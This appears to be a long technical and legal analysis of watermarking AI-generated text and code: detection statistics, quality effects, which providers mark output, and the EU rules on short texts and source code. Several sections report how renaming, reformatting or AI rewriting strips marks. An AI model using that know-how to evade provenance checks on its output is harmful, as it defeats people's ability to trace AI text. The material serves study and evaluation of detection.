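The last column compares the signal with chance. In an unmarked text of 400 tokens, the number of 1s varies around 200 with a standard deviation of 10. An excess of 50 is five standard deviations and very unlikely to occur by chance, while an excess of 2 is well within normal variation. The bias cannot exceed 0.25, even with unlimited choice.

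Real answers mix the two. Suppose that in the deposit answer, 100 of the 400 tokens offer a choice between two equally good words and the other 300 are 99% certain. The expected excess is 100 × 0.125 + 300 × 0.005, or 14, which is only 1.4 standard deviations. A detector that could ignore the 300 predictable tokens would measure an excess of 12.5 with a standard deviation of 5, or 2.5 standard deviations. But the detector doesn't run the language model, so it can't identify which tokens were predictable.

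Entropy in bits, the measure used so far, is only a rough guide to the bias. A step with two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit. A step where one word has a probability of 90% and forty others share the remaining 10% equally has almost exactly the same entropy. The bias is 0.125 in the first case but 0.047 in the second, where two random draws will usually both land on the 90% word. Delbianco and colleagues therefore replace the usual entropy with collision entropy, −log C, when they calculate how much evidence a text contains.

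Anthropic says that the watermark is not applied where the text has to be exact. Its example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which only "Mathematica" can complete. The formula alone would have nearly this effect, but a provider could also switch the watermark off below a certain entropy. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no provider discloses whether it does this, or for what share of its output.

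The temperature setting matters for the same reason. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% gives a bias of 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the bias to 0.028, and at zero it disappears because the software always takes the most likely token. The model also matters. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. A provider's watermark could therefore weaken when it switches to a new model, even if the watermarking software stays the same.

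### Why thirty layers are not thirty times as strong

Each added layer gives the detector another g-value per token, which makes the score less dependent on chance. But each layer also reduces, on average, the randomness left in the model's choice of word. With two equally likely words, the first layer leaves the probabilities at 50% each if the g-values are equal and shifts them to 75% and 25% if they are not. On average, C rises from 0.5 to 0.5625, so the bias falls from 0.125 in the first layer to 0.109 in the second. In the third layer it is 0.097.

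According to *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026), the supplementary proofs for SynthID-Text show that each watermark layer leaves less choice for later layers, unless the next token was already certain. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) extends the proof to every existing method that stacks distortion-free layers. It also proposes making each layer weaker, so that more choice remains for later ones. In the paper's experiments, this made the combined watermark easier to detect and more robust.

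Some detectors compensate for the decline by giving the early layers more weight. But adding layers cannot make up for a text's predictability, because every layer depends on the same limited choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text outperformed Aaronson's scheme mainly in low-entropy settings, and that the gap was smaller when the model had plenty of freedom.

### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

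Users thought so when Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the business press reported that people were cancelling subscriptions in protest, and a GitHub tool that claimed to remove the mark received more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

In the largest test of how watermarking affects quality, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. It compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both in favour of the watermarked model, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions by Gemma 7B, one of Google's open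 models. They had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

The live test is strong evidence that ordinary users do not notice the mark, but Google ran it and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the result. The test also covered only the configuration with two competitors per match, for which theory predicts no loss of quality. A person who rates one answer cannot tell whether the answers to other people have become more alike.

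Nemecek and colleagues independently tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 questions, they generated a marked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random seed, and a second unmarked answer from a different seed to show how much two ordinary answers differ. The mark lowered perplexity by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the seed shifted it by 1.5% on Llama. A language model used as a judge rated most pairs as ties, and the marked answers had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%. These results may not apply to computer code, where a single wrong token can break a program.

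The study covers only English questions and uses a machine as judge. It provides no direct evidence about Gemini or Claude, whose settings are secret. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it has not released the data. A provider could settle the question by publishing pairs of answers from the same model with the mark on and off. Nemecek and colleagues ask for such pairs and consider them cheap to produce.

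Speed is a smaller concern. In Google's tests, watermarking with 30 layers raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. Providers that use speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens at a time and a large model accepts or rejects them, face a harder tradeoff. Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways of combining this with the watermark. One keeps the full speed but may weaken the mark, while the other protects the mark but is somewhat slower. Users cannot see which one a provider has chosen.

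### Which providers mark their text

Public information about how providers mark text is uneven. Google has used SynthID-Text in the Gemini chatbot since 2024, well before the legal duty to mark AI-generated content began.

Anthropic's text watermarks have the widest coverage. Its models released on or after 2 August 2026 carried the mark from the start, and it has since added the mark to older ones. It now lists 19 models with text watermarks, which also appear when customers use supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A European law prompted the watermarks, but Anthropic applies them worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit them to one region.

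Six of the 19 models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6) may not mark text reliably if the temperature, top-p or top-k differs from the default. The bias formula would explain this for a low temperature, but not for a higher one, which gives the model more choice. Anthropic's help page gives no reason. Dathathri and colleagues describe SynthID-Text as compatible with every temperature above zero, so the method itself is not the obstacle. If the property-software firm runs its chatbot on Haiku 4.5 and lowers the temperature to get more consistent answers, the agent may receive unmarked text. Because the firm is the provider of the chatbot, this is a legal problem for the firm as well as a technical one for Anthropic.

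OpenAI took longer to adopt text watermarking, although it had built a watermark years earlier. In 2024 it explained why it had not released it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, two of its worries were that even a low false-positive rate would wrongly flag a great deal of text at its scale, and that the burden would fall more heavily on non-native speakers who rely on AI to help them write. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, still describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, but announces that the company will introduce them in phases.

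OpenAI's text watermarking system, textGrain, covers eligible output of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can opt in anywhere in the world. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that API customers could do so immediately and that marking in ChatGPT and Codex would follow within weeks.

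| Service | Text watermark | Where it applies | Does the customer have to switch it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini chatbot | SynthID-Text | In use since 2024 | No |
| Claude, including API and cloud partners | A version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide | No |
| ChatGPT and Codex | textGrain | Eligible output in the EU | No |
| OpenAI API | textGrain | Worldwide | Yes |

The last row matters for the deposit email. If the property-software firm built its chatbot on a current Claude model, the answer has a watermark even if nobody at the firm knows about Article 50(2). If it used OpenAI's API, the answer has a watermark only if somebody turned it on, and a small firm may assume, as DLA Piper warned, that its supplier has done this.

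Much less is public about other companies. Microsoft and Meta have signed the Code. Claude text sold through Microsoft's cloud carries Anthropic's mark, but little is public about how Microsoft or the French developer Mistral marks text from its own models. In August, the software news site InfoQ (2026) described Meta's measures in connection with images, audio and video. Meta also releases models that people run on their own computers, where they control whether the sampling software adds a watermark.

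Even for Claude, outsiders mainly have to rely on the company's word. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect the watermark without the key. He had Claude models write one of nine forty-digit numbers, which differed only in the last digit, and then choose between plums, limes, dates and kiwis. A watermark seeded by the preceding tokens should shift the choice of fruit in the same way each time a given number appears, however the sentence began.

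In September 2026, when Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as unmarked, the share of its most common fruit varied by 12 percentage points between the numbers. On 8 November, after Anthropic had listed it as marked, it varied by 47 points with the same prompts. The pattern closely resembled that of Fable 5.1, which was marked from its release, as one would expect if both used the same key. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also moved to the marked list, showed no shift of this kind. Desyatirikov used the default settings, so the caveat about temperature does not explain the result.

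The test cannot prove that a mark is present. An open model without a watermark varied by 59 points under the same procedure, apparently because it associates certain digits with certain fruits. The planned test on Fable 5.1 was inconclusive because the model refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others. The before-and-after comparison on Sonnet 5 is better evidence, because a built-in preference for a fruit is unlikely to have appeared between September and November in an otherwise unchanged model. Only Anthropic's own detector could settle whether Haiku 4.5 carries a mark.

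## Short answers: too little text to carry a mark

A detector needs enough text to tell a watermark from chance, so a watermark that works as designed can still be impossible to find in a short answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for Isaac Newton's most famous work, and it answers: "Isaac Newton's most famous work is the Principia Mathematica, which he published in 1687." The answer has about 20 tokens. In SynthID-Text, the g-value of each token (the 0 or 1 that the secret key assigns to it) depends on the four tokens before it, so a detector that sees only the answer can score about 16 tokens. By chance, about eight of their g-values would be 1s, with a standard deviation of two.

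The answer also gives the software few choices of words. In Anthropic's example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Principia". If four of the 16 tokens offer two equally good words, such as "famous" and "celebrated", and the other 12 offer no choice, the watermark raises the number of 1s by an average of 0.5, a quarter of the standard deviation.

If the chatbot replies with the title alone, the reply cannot carry a mark. Many books on the history of physics contain the same two words, so a detector that reported them as marked would be wrong about all of those books. Better watermarks cannot solve this problem, because when only one answer is right, the marked and unmarked versions are the same string of characters.

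### How much text a detector needs

For text that nobody has edited, a short formula gives the length at which detection becomes dependable:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4ε²)

Here n is the number of tokens the detector can score, and the bias, ε, is the average amount by which the watermark raises the chance of a 1 above one half. The bias equals (1 − C)/4 and depends on the choice available at each step.

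The value z₁ depends on the false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, it is 2.33, because only 1% of unmarked texts score more than 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The value z₂ depends on the share of marked texts the detector may miss. At a miss rate of 5%, it is 1.64, because 5% of marked texts by chance score more than 1.64 standard deviations below their own average.

In n tokens, the watermark adds nε extra 1s on average, while the standard deviation of the number of 1s is √n/2. This average excess is therefore 2ε√n standard deviations, and it has to reach z₁ + z₂, or 3.97. Solving for n gives the formula. Because n is proportional to 1/ε², a text with half the bias has to be four times as long.

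Delbianco and colleagues use this calculation to plan watermark tests. Their simulated texts had average biases of 0.095 and 0.047. The third row below adds text that is almost completely predictable.

| Average bias | Comparable choice between two words at every step | Tokens needed | English words, roughly | Share of marked texts recognised at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 75% to 25% | about 440 | 330 | 64% |
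| 0.047 | 90% to 10% | about 1,800 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 0.005 | 99% to 1% | about 160,000 | 120,000 | 1.4% |

The last row requires a text as long as a substantial novel. At 200 tokens, the detector would recognise 1.4% of texts marked this way, hardly more than the 1% of unmarked texts it flags by mistake.

The letting agent's answer about the deposit falls between the second and third rows. If 100 of its 400 tokens offer two equally good words and the other 300 are 99% certain, the average bias is 0.035. The answer would have to be about 3,200 tokens long, eight times its actual length, for the detector to recognise it reliably. At 400 tokens, the detector would recognise it about 18% of the time.

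These figures assume a single-layer tournament, so they do not predict how the detectors for Gemini or Claude perform. Real systems use more layers and get more evidence from each token, though the evidence grows more slowly than the number of layers. Even if 30 layers cut the required length by a factor of 30, the most predictable text would still need more than 5,000 tokens.

Other watermarks depend on entropy too. For marks of the kind Aaronson proposed, *TextSeal* gives a lower bound on the average score of a marked text. This bound exceeds the average for unmarked text by a margin proportional to the text's total entropy. A twenty-token answer that states a settled fact has very little entropy, so the guaranteed margin is small.

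### Forcing a stronger mark into a short answer

A provider could try to compensate for short text by favouring certain "green-list" tokens more heavily. *DMark* (2025) tested this on diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Reliable detection in texts under 50 tokens required a green-list bonus, δ, of at least 5, which significantly reduced the quality of the writing.

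Such a bonus makes factual answers unreliable. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99% but is on the red list, the bonus could raise a wrong green-list word from 1% to 60%, so the chatbot would get the title wrong more often than right.

Gentler marks may also make text less accurate. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language models documents containing the facts they needed and compared their answers with and without a watermark. All six methods tested, including the green list and a version of SynthID, lowered factual accuracy, and the loss was generally larger where the mark was easier to detect. With the green list, accuracy fell most for numbers and dates.

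The result for SynthID is surprising, because a method that leaves the average probabilities unchanged should correct about as many answers as it spoils. Ye and colleagues attribute part of the loss to gradual drift. The model reads each marked word before it writes the next one, and slightly different wording can shift its attention away from the source document. In their example, a model that writes "session" instead of "meeting" then gives the date as 21 May instead of 12 May. This explains why individual answers change, but not why errors should outnumber corrections. Google's live test found no difference in users' thumbs-up ratings, but these are a poor check on whether details such as dates are correct.

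Ye and colleagues propose switching off the watermark for names, dates, numbers and other facts that appear in the source document. This, combined with a change that directs the model's attention back to the document, removed about 90% of the additional errors at a setting where the detector still found 90% of marked texts. The software can mark the words around the facts in a long answer, but an answer that consists only of "14 days" has no other words to mark.

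*WaterSearch* (2025) tries several wordings and keeps those with a stronger mark, which made short texts easier to detect. This could help with a product description, which a model can phrase in many ways, but an answer that is just a book title has no alternative wordings to compare.

### The Code's 200-token rule

The Code defines "very short text" as text that, in many cases, cannot be watermarked with even a basic level of reliability. It sets the threshold at 200 tokens for now, and the drafters expect this to fall as methods improve. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, compares the final version with the earlier drafts and reports that the final version introduced this number.

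The limit applies only to the watermark, so a signatory must still attach signed metadata to a 100-word answer that the chatbot delivers as a Word document.

Counting tokens is also a crude way to draw the line. The Code's glossary does not define a token, and models divide text differently, so the same paragraph might be 190 tokens for one provider and 210 for another. More importantly, a token count doesn't reflect how predictable the text is. Delbianco and colleagues tested texts of 1,600 tokens after replacing 15% of the tokens. The detector gave no clear answer for 5% of the more varied texts and 52% of the more predictable ones. A limit based on entropy would fit the problem better, but only the provider could apply it easily, because the calculation requires the model's probabilities at every step.

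Delbianco and colleagues also simulated light editing at the Code's limit by replacing one token in ten with a random one. Their detector could return "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". At 200 tokens, it recognised 24% of the marked texts, was inconclusive about two-thirds, and wrongly returned "not supported" for most of the rest. At 3,200 tokens, it recognised 90%, close to the maximum, because the researchers had set the procedure to rule out the mark in up to 10% of marked texts.

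The simulation used invented probabilities, a single tournament layer and random word insertions in place of human editing, so the exact percentages will differ for a real chatbot. The gap in detection between the two lengths still matters, because the Code's duty begins at the length where detection did badly. Delbianco and colleagues note that a duty to mark text does not guarantee that the mark can be detected.

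The European Commission considers that a mark without a detector does not comply with Article 50(2), but the provision does not guarantee a clear result for each text. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to measure how accuracy changes with the length and meaning of the content, and ask for "low error rates" without setting a figure.

Providers have little reason to leave answers under 200 tokens unmarked. The software generates the first word before anyone knows how long the answer will be, so the simplest solution is to mark everything, as Anthropic says it does for its supported models. Anthropic's help page lists very short passages among the reasons a detector may find no watermark. The answer about Newton may therefore contain a watermark that no detector could find.

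### Which short outputs the Guidelines exclude

The Guidelines exclude output in the form of "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters" from Article 50(2). Their examples are single words, image captions, labels on buttons and data, and alt-text (picture descriptions that software reads aloud to blind people). Neither the Guidelines nor the Commission's FAQ page gives a maximum length.

Read literally, the Guidelines' exclusion for sequences of letters covers every text, but the examples suggest something much shorter than 200 tokens. A 120-word answer about the deposit, at roughly 160 tokens, is therefore too long for that exclusion and too short for the Code's watermarking rule. A signatory that leaves it unmarked complies with the Code but may not comply with the Act, because the Act's marking duty has no minimum length. An authority is unlikely to object after the Commission has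 assessed the Code as adequate, but a court could disagree. Providers can avoid this uncertainty by marking all text.

As with most exemptions, the Commission bases this one on the purpose of the rule. It argues that such fragments carry no risk of deception and that people are not meant to act on them. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, another law firm's summary, gives the same interpretation of the exclusion.

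This reasoning does not fit the examples well. People are supposed to act on a button's label, and a blind person relies on alt-text to know what a picture shows. A caption can mislead as effectively as a synthetic image, for example if "Police fire on protesters outside the town hall" appears under a real photograph of a training exercise.

The technical limit explains the examples better than a low risk of deception does, since none of them is long enough to hold a detectable watermark. But if feasibility were the reason, the exclusion should extend much further, to at least the Code's 200 tokens. An exclusion based on feasibility would also shrink as watermarks improve, as the Code's limit is supposed to, whereas one based on a low risk of deception would stay the same.

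There is a reasonable case for the Commission's approach. A button label or a caption usually belongs to a larger page or app, and the effort of marking each fragment separately would outweigh the benefit to readers. For a short fact, accuracy also matters more than origin. A tenant who reads "14 days" needs to know whether the deadline is right, which a mark would not show.

### Reviews, posts and chat replies

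For other short texts, the origin matters most. A review is useful because a customer wrote it after using the product. Suppose the letting agent asks the chatbot for 40 reviews by satisfied tenants, each about 50 tokens long, and posts them on a ratings website. These are sentences that people are meant to believe, unlike the fragments the Guidelines exclude. But each is far below 200 tokens, so the Code does not require a watermark. If the provider adds one anyway, the detector can score 46 tokens per review and, at a bias of 0.095, would recognise about 15% of the reviews.

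The letting agent's own duties probably do not make up for the missing mark. A deployer must label text on matters of public interest, whatever its length. That would cover a two-sentence health warning that a company publishes without human review, but probably not praise for a letting agency. A private individual who posts a false health warning for no professional purpose is not a deployer and has no duty to label it.

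Chat replies are better protected because a different provision, Article 50(1), requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission's examples include bots on social networks. An invisible mark is not enough to meet this requirement. A notice works for a five-word reply as well as for a long one because it does not depend on the wording. However, the requirement covers only direct interaction. If a support worker asks an AI system for a reply, checks it and sends it to the customer, the Commission does not require the system to identify itself. The customer receives a short text with no notice and, if the provider follows only the Code's minimum, no watermark.

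### Combining many posts

A website could try to get enough evidence by testing many short texts together. Their scores can be added, so the formula applies to the total number of tokens. At a bias of 0.095, the test needs about 440 tokens, or ten of the agent's reviews. At 0.047, it needs 39 reviews, and the agent has posted 40.

The calculation assumes that one provider's system wrote all the reviews with the same key. If only a share of them carries the mark, the average bias falls in proportion, and the length needed rises with the inverse square of that share. Suppose the agency's page also has 120 genuine reviews of the same length, so a quarter of the total is marked. At a bias of 0.095, the website then needs 16 times as much text, or about 7,000 tokens, and the page has just enough at about 7,400. At 0.047, the website would need more than 600 reviews, a quarter of them marked.

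The choice of texts to combine also matters. Combining posts by account suits a social network where one person posts every day. But someone who writes fake reviews as 40 different tenants will use 40 accounts, so a ratings website would do better to combine all the reviews of one business.

Repeated phrases can distort the result. If many reviews contain "I rented a flat through this agency", its words score the same each time, so forty copies provide no more evidence than one. The detector should therefore count each combination of context and word only once. Otherwise, it could flag a person who ends every post with the same sentence because that sentence happens to score well.

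Large websites also run many tests. To wrongly flag only about one in a million businesses with no marked reviews, a website would have to raise z₁ from 2.33 to 4.75, which at a bias of 0.095 would increase the number of reviews needed from 10 to 25. If the website instead tested each review separately and acted on any positive result, a business with 100 unmarked reviews would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged. Delbianco and colleagues therefore say anyone who tests many documents should choose a correction in advance.

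A positive result for the combined reviews indicates that some of them came from a particular provider's system, but it does not identify which ones or show that they are invented. A real tenant's account written up by the chatbot would raise the page's score as much as a review from a tenant the agent made up.

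## Computer code: exact text and a legal exemption

The firm that built the letting agent's chatbot probably uses AI to write its own software too. Suppose a programmer there asks for a Python function that works out how much money a tenant gets back:

```python
def refund(deposit, interest, damage, unpaid_rent):
    # Work out what the tenant gets back
    held = deposit + interest
    owed = damage + unpaid_rent
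    return max(held - owed, 0)
```

### Fixed and free tokens

Python's syntax requires the words `def` and `return`, the brackets, the commas, the colon and the indentation. Without the colon, the program will not run. The function's purpose determines other tokens, so `held - owed` cannot become `owed - held`, because the firm would then refund the wrong amount.

The model could write the rest differently. It could call the variable `total` or `funds` instead of `held`. It could reword or omit the comment, since Python ignores everything after the `#`. It could also swap the third and fourth lines, since neither uses the other's result.

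The model can choose each name only once, so it has less freedom here than it seems. After writing `held` in the third line, it has to write `held` again in the last. If other parts of the program already call the function `refund`, that name is fixed as well. The function has about 50 tokens. If 15 of them offer two equally good options, a single-layer SynthID-Text tournament adds about 1.9 to the detector's count of 1s, which varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3.5.

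*Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) used an open model for writing code to compare the entropy of structural tokens (keywords, operators and delimiters such as brackets) and content tokens (names, numbers and quoted text). Content tokens had higher entropy in every set of programming problems tested.

### How formatting and renaming disturb a mark

Programmers routinely change the parts of code that can vary without affecting what it does, often with a tool. A formatter rearranges spaces, line breaks and quotation marks to fit a house style, and many teams run one automatically whenever somebody saves or submits code. Another common tool renames a variable everywhere it occurs.

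If a colleague renames `owed` to `deductions`, the word changes in two places. Because SynthID-Text's g-values depend on the preceding four tokens, each change also affects the scores of the next four tokens. Up to ten of the function's 50 tokens then have random scores. A formatter can have a similar effect without changing any words, because language models also encode spaces and line breaks as tokens or parts of tokens.

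Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIX*, tested SWEET, an earlier watermark for code, and found that its detector recognised only 21% of marked programs after random renaming. They explain that a new name might take up five tokens instead of two, so the detector no longer groups the tokens as the generating software did. The formatting tool Black also defeated SWEET by shifting the boundaries between tokens. Renaming or reformatting code can therefore remove the watermark unintentionally, much as an email program might if it rewrote part of every message before sending it.

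### SynthID-Text on prose and on code

When users protested against Claude's watermark in August 2026, their most prominent complaint was that it would make generated code worse. Nemecek and colleagues also tested this claim, using SynthID-Text set to two competitors per match and the same two models as for prose.

They took 364 programming problems from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP, and had each model write ten programs per problem with the watermark and ten without it. As with prose, a second unmarked set from a different random seed served as a control. A program counted as correct if it passed the tests that come with the problem. Before the experiment, they decided to treat results that differed by up to five percentage points as equivalent.

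They then ran a detector on the same programs and on the answers to their 500 prose questions. It scored each text by its average g-value, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked outputs at each length. They also calculated the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

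| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs without the watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| AUROC on code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| AUROC on prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Marked prose recognised at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose recognised at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

On Gemma, the watermark changed correctness less than a new random seed did. On Llama, it lowered correctness by 3.1 points. The confidence interval excludes zero, so the loss is probably real, and it extends slightly beyond five points, so the loss may exceed the researchers' limit for equivalence.

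A loss on Llama is odd because this configuration leaves the average probabilities unchanged. It possibly occurs because that average covers all possible keys, while a test uses particular ones. If a key makes a wrong token more likely at some point in a problem, it does so in all ten attempts. Repeating the experiment with many keys would show whether the method or the choice of key caused the loss.

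Detection is the bigger problem. The code AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every program length in the experiment. Most programs were short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens, the length at which the Code's watermarking duty begins. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, and a detector must treat identical programs the same way. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector could therefore have recognised more than 70% to 76% of the marked programs in this experiment.

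The prose results are also modest. At 200 tokens, the detector missed 61% of marked answers that nobody had edited.

Because the two models are fairly small, neither these figures nor those on quality are direct evidence about Gemini or Claude. The researchers also scored texts with the plain average instead of the trained detector that Google distributes. The problems called for short functions, whereas coding tools now write entire programs. A longer program carries more of the signal, which could make detection easier if nobody reformats it, but larger models usually leave less choice at each step.

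### Marking only the free tokens

One remedy is to leave the fixed tokens unmarked. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called SWEET. At each step, the software calculates the entropy of the model's choice. If the entropy is above a threshold, the software raises the scores of the tokens on a secret green list. Otherwise the model writes as usual. The detector counts only the tokens above the same threshold, so the predictable ones do not dilute the signal.

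To do this, the detector has to calculate the entropy as well, which requires a language model and, in the published algorithm, the prompt used to generate the code. Someone who finds a function in a shared project usually has neither.

According to Nemecek and colleagues, the original result showed that applying a green list to every token makes programs fail more often, and that the threshold largely fixes this. In later tests, however, Nie and colleagues found that SWEET reduced the share of correct programs from 36.0% to 33.5% on HumanEval and from 50.4% to 42.8% on MBPP. They attribute the loss to the method not considering the program as a whole, so a choice that is harmless where the model makes it can conflict with a later line.

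Other methods choose which tokens to mark by their role in the code. STONE excludes syntax tokens. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) retested it on 164 problems and found a respectable AUROC of 0.869, but the detector recognised only 42.8% of the marked programs at a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold somebody would actually use, which also matters when interpreting other figures in this field.

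Yu and colleagues go further and check the grammar as the model writes. Their software raises a token's score only if the token is on the green list and the grammar allows it next. It raises the scores of names and literal values twice as much as those of syntax. They compared it with six earlier methods, including SWEET, STONE and SynthID-Text, by varying the strength of each mark and averaging the detector's F1 score over the same range of code correctness. F1 combines the share of marked programs that are found with the share of flagged programs that are marked.

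In one comparison on HumanEval, a new watermarking method scored 0.869 and SynthID-Text scored 0.696. A detector that called every program marked would score about 0.67 if half of them were. The new method's score fell to 0.837 when the researchers renamed variables, 0.736 when they removed comments and 0.704 when they rewrote loops. None of these edits changes what the program does.

Estimates of how much watermarking harms code correctness vary widely. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) reports that token-level marking lowered the pass rate by 48.69% on average, with a detection AUROC of only 0.78. *RMCW* (2026) tested four watermarks with Llama-3.1-8B on MBPP, and all of them reduced the share of correct programs. With the best, EXP, 36.6% of programs were correct and the AUROC was 0.907. With the worst, 13.3% were correct and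 the AUROC was about 0.80.

An AUROC of 0.907 on code is far higher than the 0.57 that Nemecek and colleagues measured on the same model. The methods and settings differ, and failed programs may also explain part of the gap. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports that programs that fail their tests often end in repeated code or text, which makes the watermark easier to detect. More than 60% of EXP's programs failed. Detection rates on code are therefore most informative when they cover only programs that work.

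### Marking finished code

Other methods mark a program after it is written by replacing parts of it with equivalent code. In Python, for instance, a programmer can write `n += 1` or `n = n + 1`, and can often replace a loop with a one-line expression. Each such choice can encode one bit of a hidden message. Correctness hardly suffers because the methods use only replacements that preserve what the program does.

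Nie and colleagues hide the message in both the variable names and the form of the code, so that if somebody changes one, the other can replace it. Their method detected 99.2% of marks on average and reduced correctness by at most 0.14 percentage points. It recognised 96% to 99% of the marked programs after random renaming and 97% to 100% after formatting. When GPT-4o rewrote the code, the rate dropped to between 51% and 54%.

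Short programs also limit these methods. Only 70 of the 164 HumanEval programs had enough suitable places for a four-bit message. The five-line refund function has few such places apart from its names.

*PromptMark* (2026) marks code only through its variable names. It instructs the model to prefer certain names and revise the code until the pattern is strong enough, which gave an AUROC of up to 0.994 with Gemini on MBPP. But the names often looked forced, and systematic renaming removes the mark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* has a watermarked model rewrite existing code. In one example, new variable names lowered the p-value from 0.12 to about 0.003, and the program still worked. At that threshold, a company checking 100,000 unmarked programs would still flag about 300 of them.

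In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed their watermark for the hardest case, in which someone asks another AI model to rewrite the code. They trained it against a model that was learning to destroy the mark. More than 99.7% of the marked programs still passed their tests. The detection AUROC was about 0.97 on untouched code and 0.90 after half the variables were renamed. After rewriting by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it averaged 0.742, better than the two rival methods but far from dependable.

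The message has only four bits, and the detector reports a mark when all four match. An unmarked program matches by chance one time in 16, or about 6%. In the test with one of the rewriting models, the detector recognised 46% of the marked programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the unmarked ones. At that rate, 100,000 unmarked programs would produce 4,600 false alarms. A longer message would reduce false alarms, but fewer programs would have room for it.

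A whole software project has more room for a mark. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) presents PlaceMark, which hides a 64-bit message in the placement of a project's modules. The researchers tested it on three large open-source projects, Django, Salt and Pylint. Reformatting the code, removing every comment and renaming every local variable changed none of the message's bits. The researchers did not test renaming files or top-level definitions, which does affect the features that hold the message. The method also does not help once a programmer copies the refund function into another project.

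### Why the Guidelines exclude source code

Source code fits the Guidelines' definition of text because people can read and interpret its characters, but the Guidelines exclude it. The exclusion covers content written in programming, scripting, markup, query and configuration languages for a computer to interpret, compile or execute, including database queries and software libraries.

As with short outputs, the European Commission relies on the purpose of the rule. It argues that code has little to do with deception and that people are not meant to interpret, verify or act on it.

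Part of this argument is weak, because programmers do read code, and they review each other's work to interpret and verify it. The claim about deception is more convincing. A program rarely misleads anyone about the world just because a machine wrote it, though a teacher grading a programming exercise or an employer testing applicants may be misled, since both rely on a person having done the work. Nie and colleagues give other reasons for tracing code, including copyright, plagiarism and security flaws, but these have little to do with the aim of Article 50(2).

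The measurements would support a different justification for exempting code, which is that no current technique marks it reliably. An exemption on that basis, like one for short outputs, would have to narrow as detection improved. It would also be harder to extend to long comments, which a model can word as freely as any other prose.

Nemecek and colleagues assume that code must be detectable as AI-generated, like other text, which contradicts the Guidelines. If the Court of Justice agreed with them, providers would have to mark code despite the poor results, because a provider can cite technical limits to justify a weak mark but not to omit one. A provider whose model already watermarks everything would have marked its code, but it would struggle to show that anyone could detect the mark.

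### Comments, documentation and web pages

The exclusion is less certain where code contains sentences for human readers. According to the Guidelines, the exclusion "may also include" comments and contextual information that form an integral part of the source code. The one-line comment in the refund function presumably qualifies. A 500-word essay on tenancy law that a chatbot writes as a code comment might not, since readers don't need it to understand the function.

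In *Part 1*, its commentary on the draft Guidelines, the Irish law firm William Fry says the exclusion probably covers comments and docstrings (descriptions at the start of a function) but not separate documentation or explanations. The firm advises providers not to assume a blanket exemption. On its reading, if the programmer asks in a chat window for the refund function and an explanation, the code needs no mark, but the 300-word explanation below it does.

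Docstrings make the distinction between source code and ordinary documentation even less clear, because programmers use tools that collect them and publish them as a manual on a website. The AI provider does not control this step and may never learn of it. A cautious provider would therefore mark docstrings when the model writes them.

Coding tools also write text that describes code but isn't part of it. A programmer who submits a change usually adds a short message, and often a longer description for the colleagues who will review it. People are meant to read and act on the description, so if an AI system writes it, it seems to fall under Article 50(2) like other text. Most of the short messages would still be below the Code's 200-token threshold.

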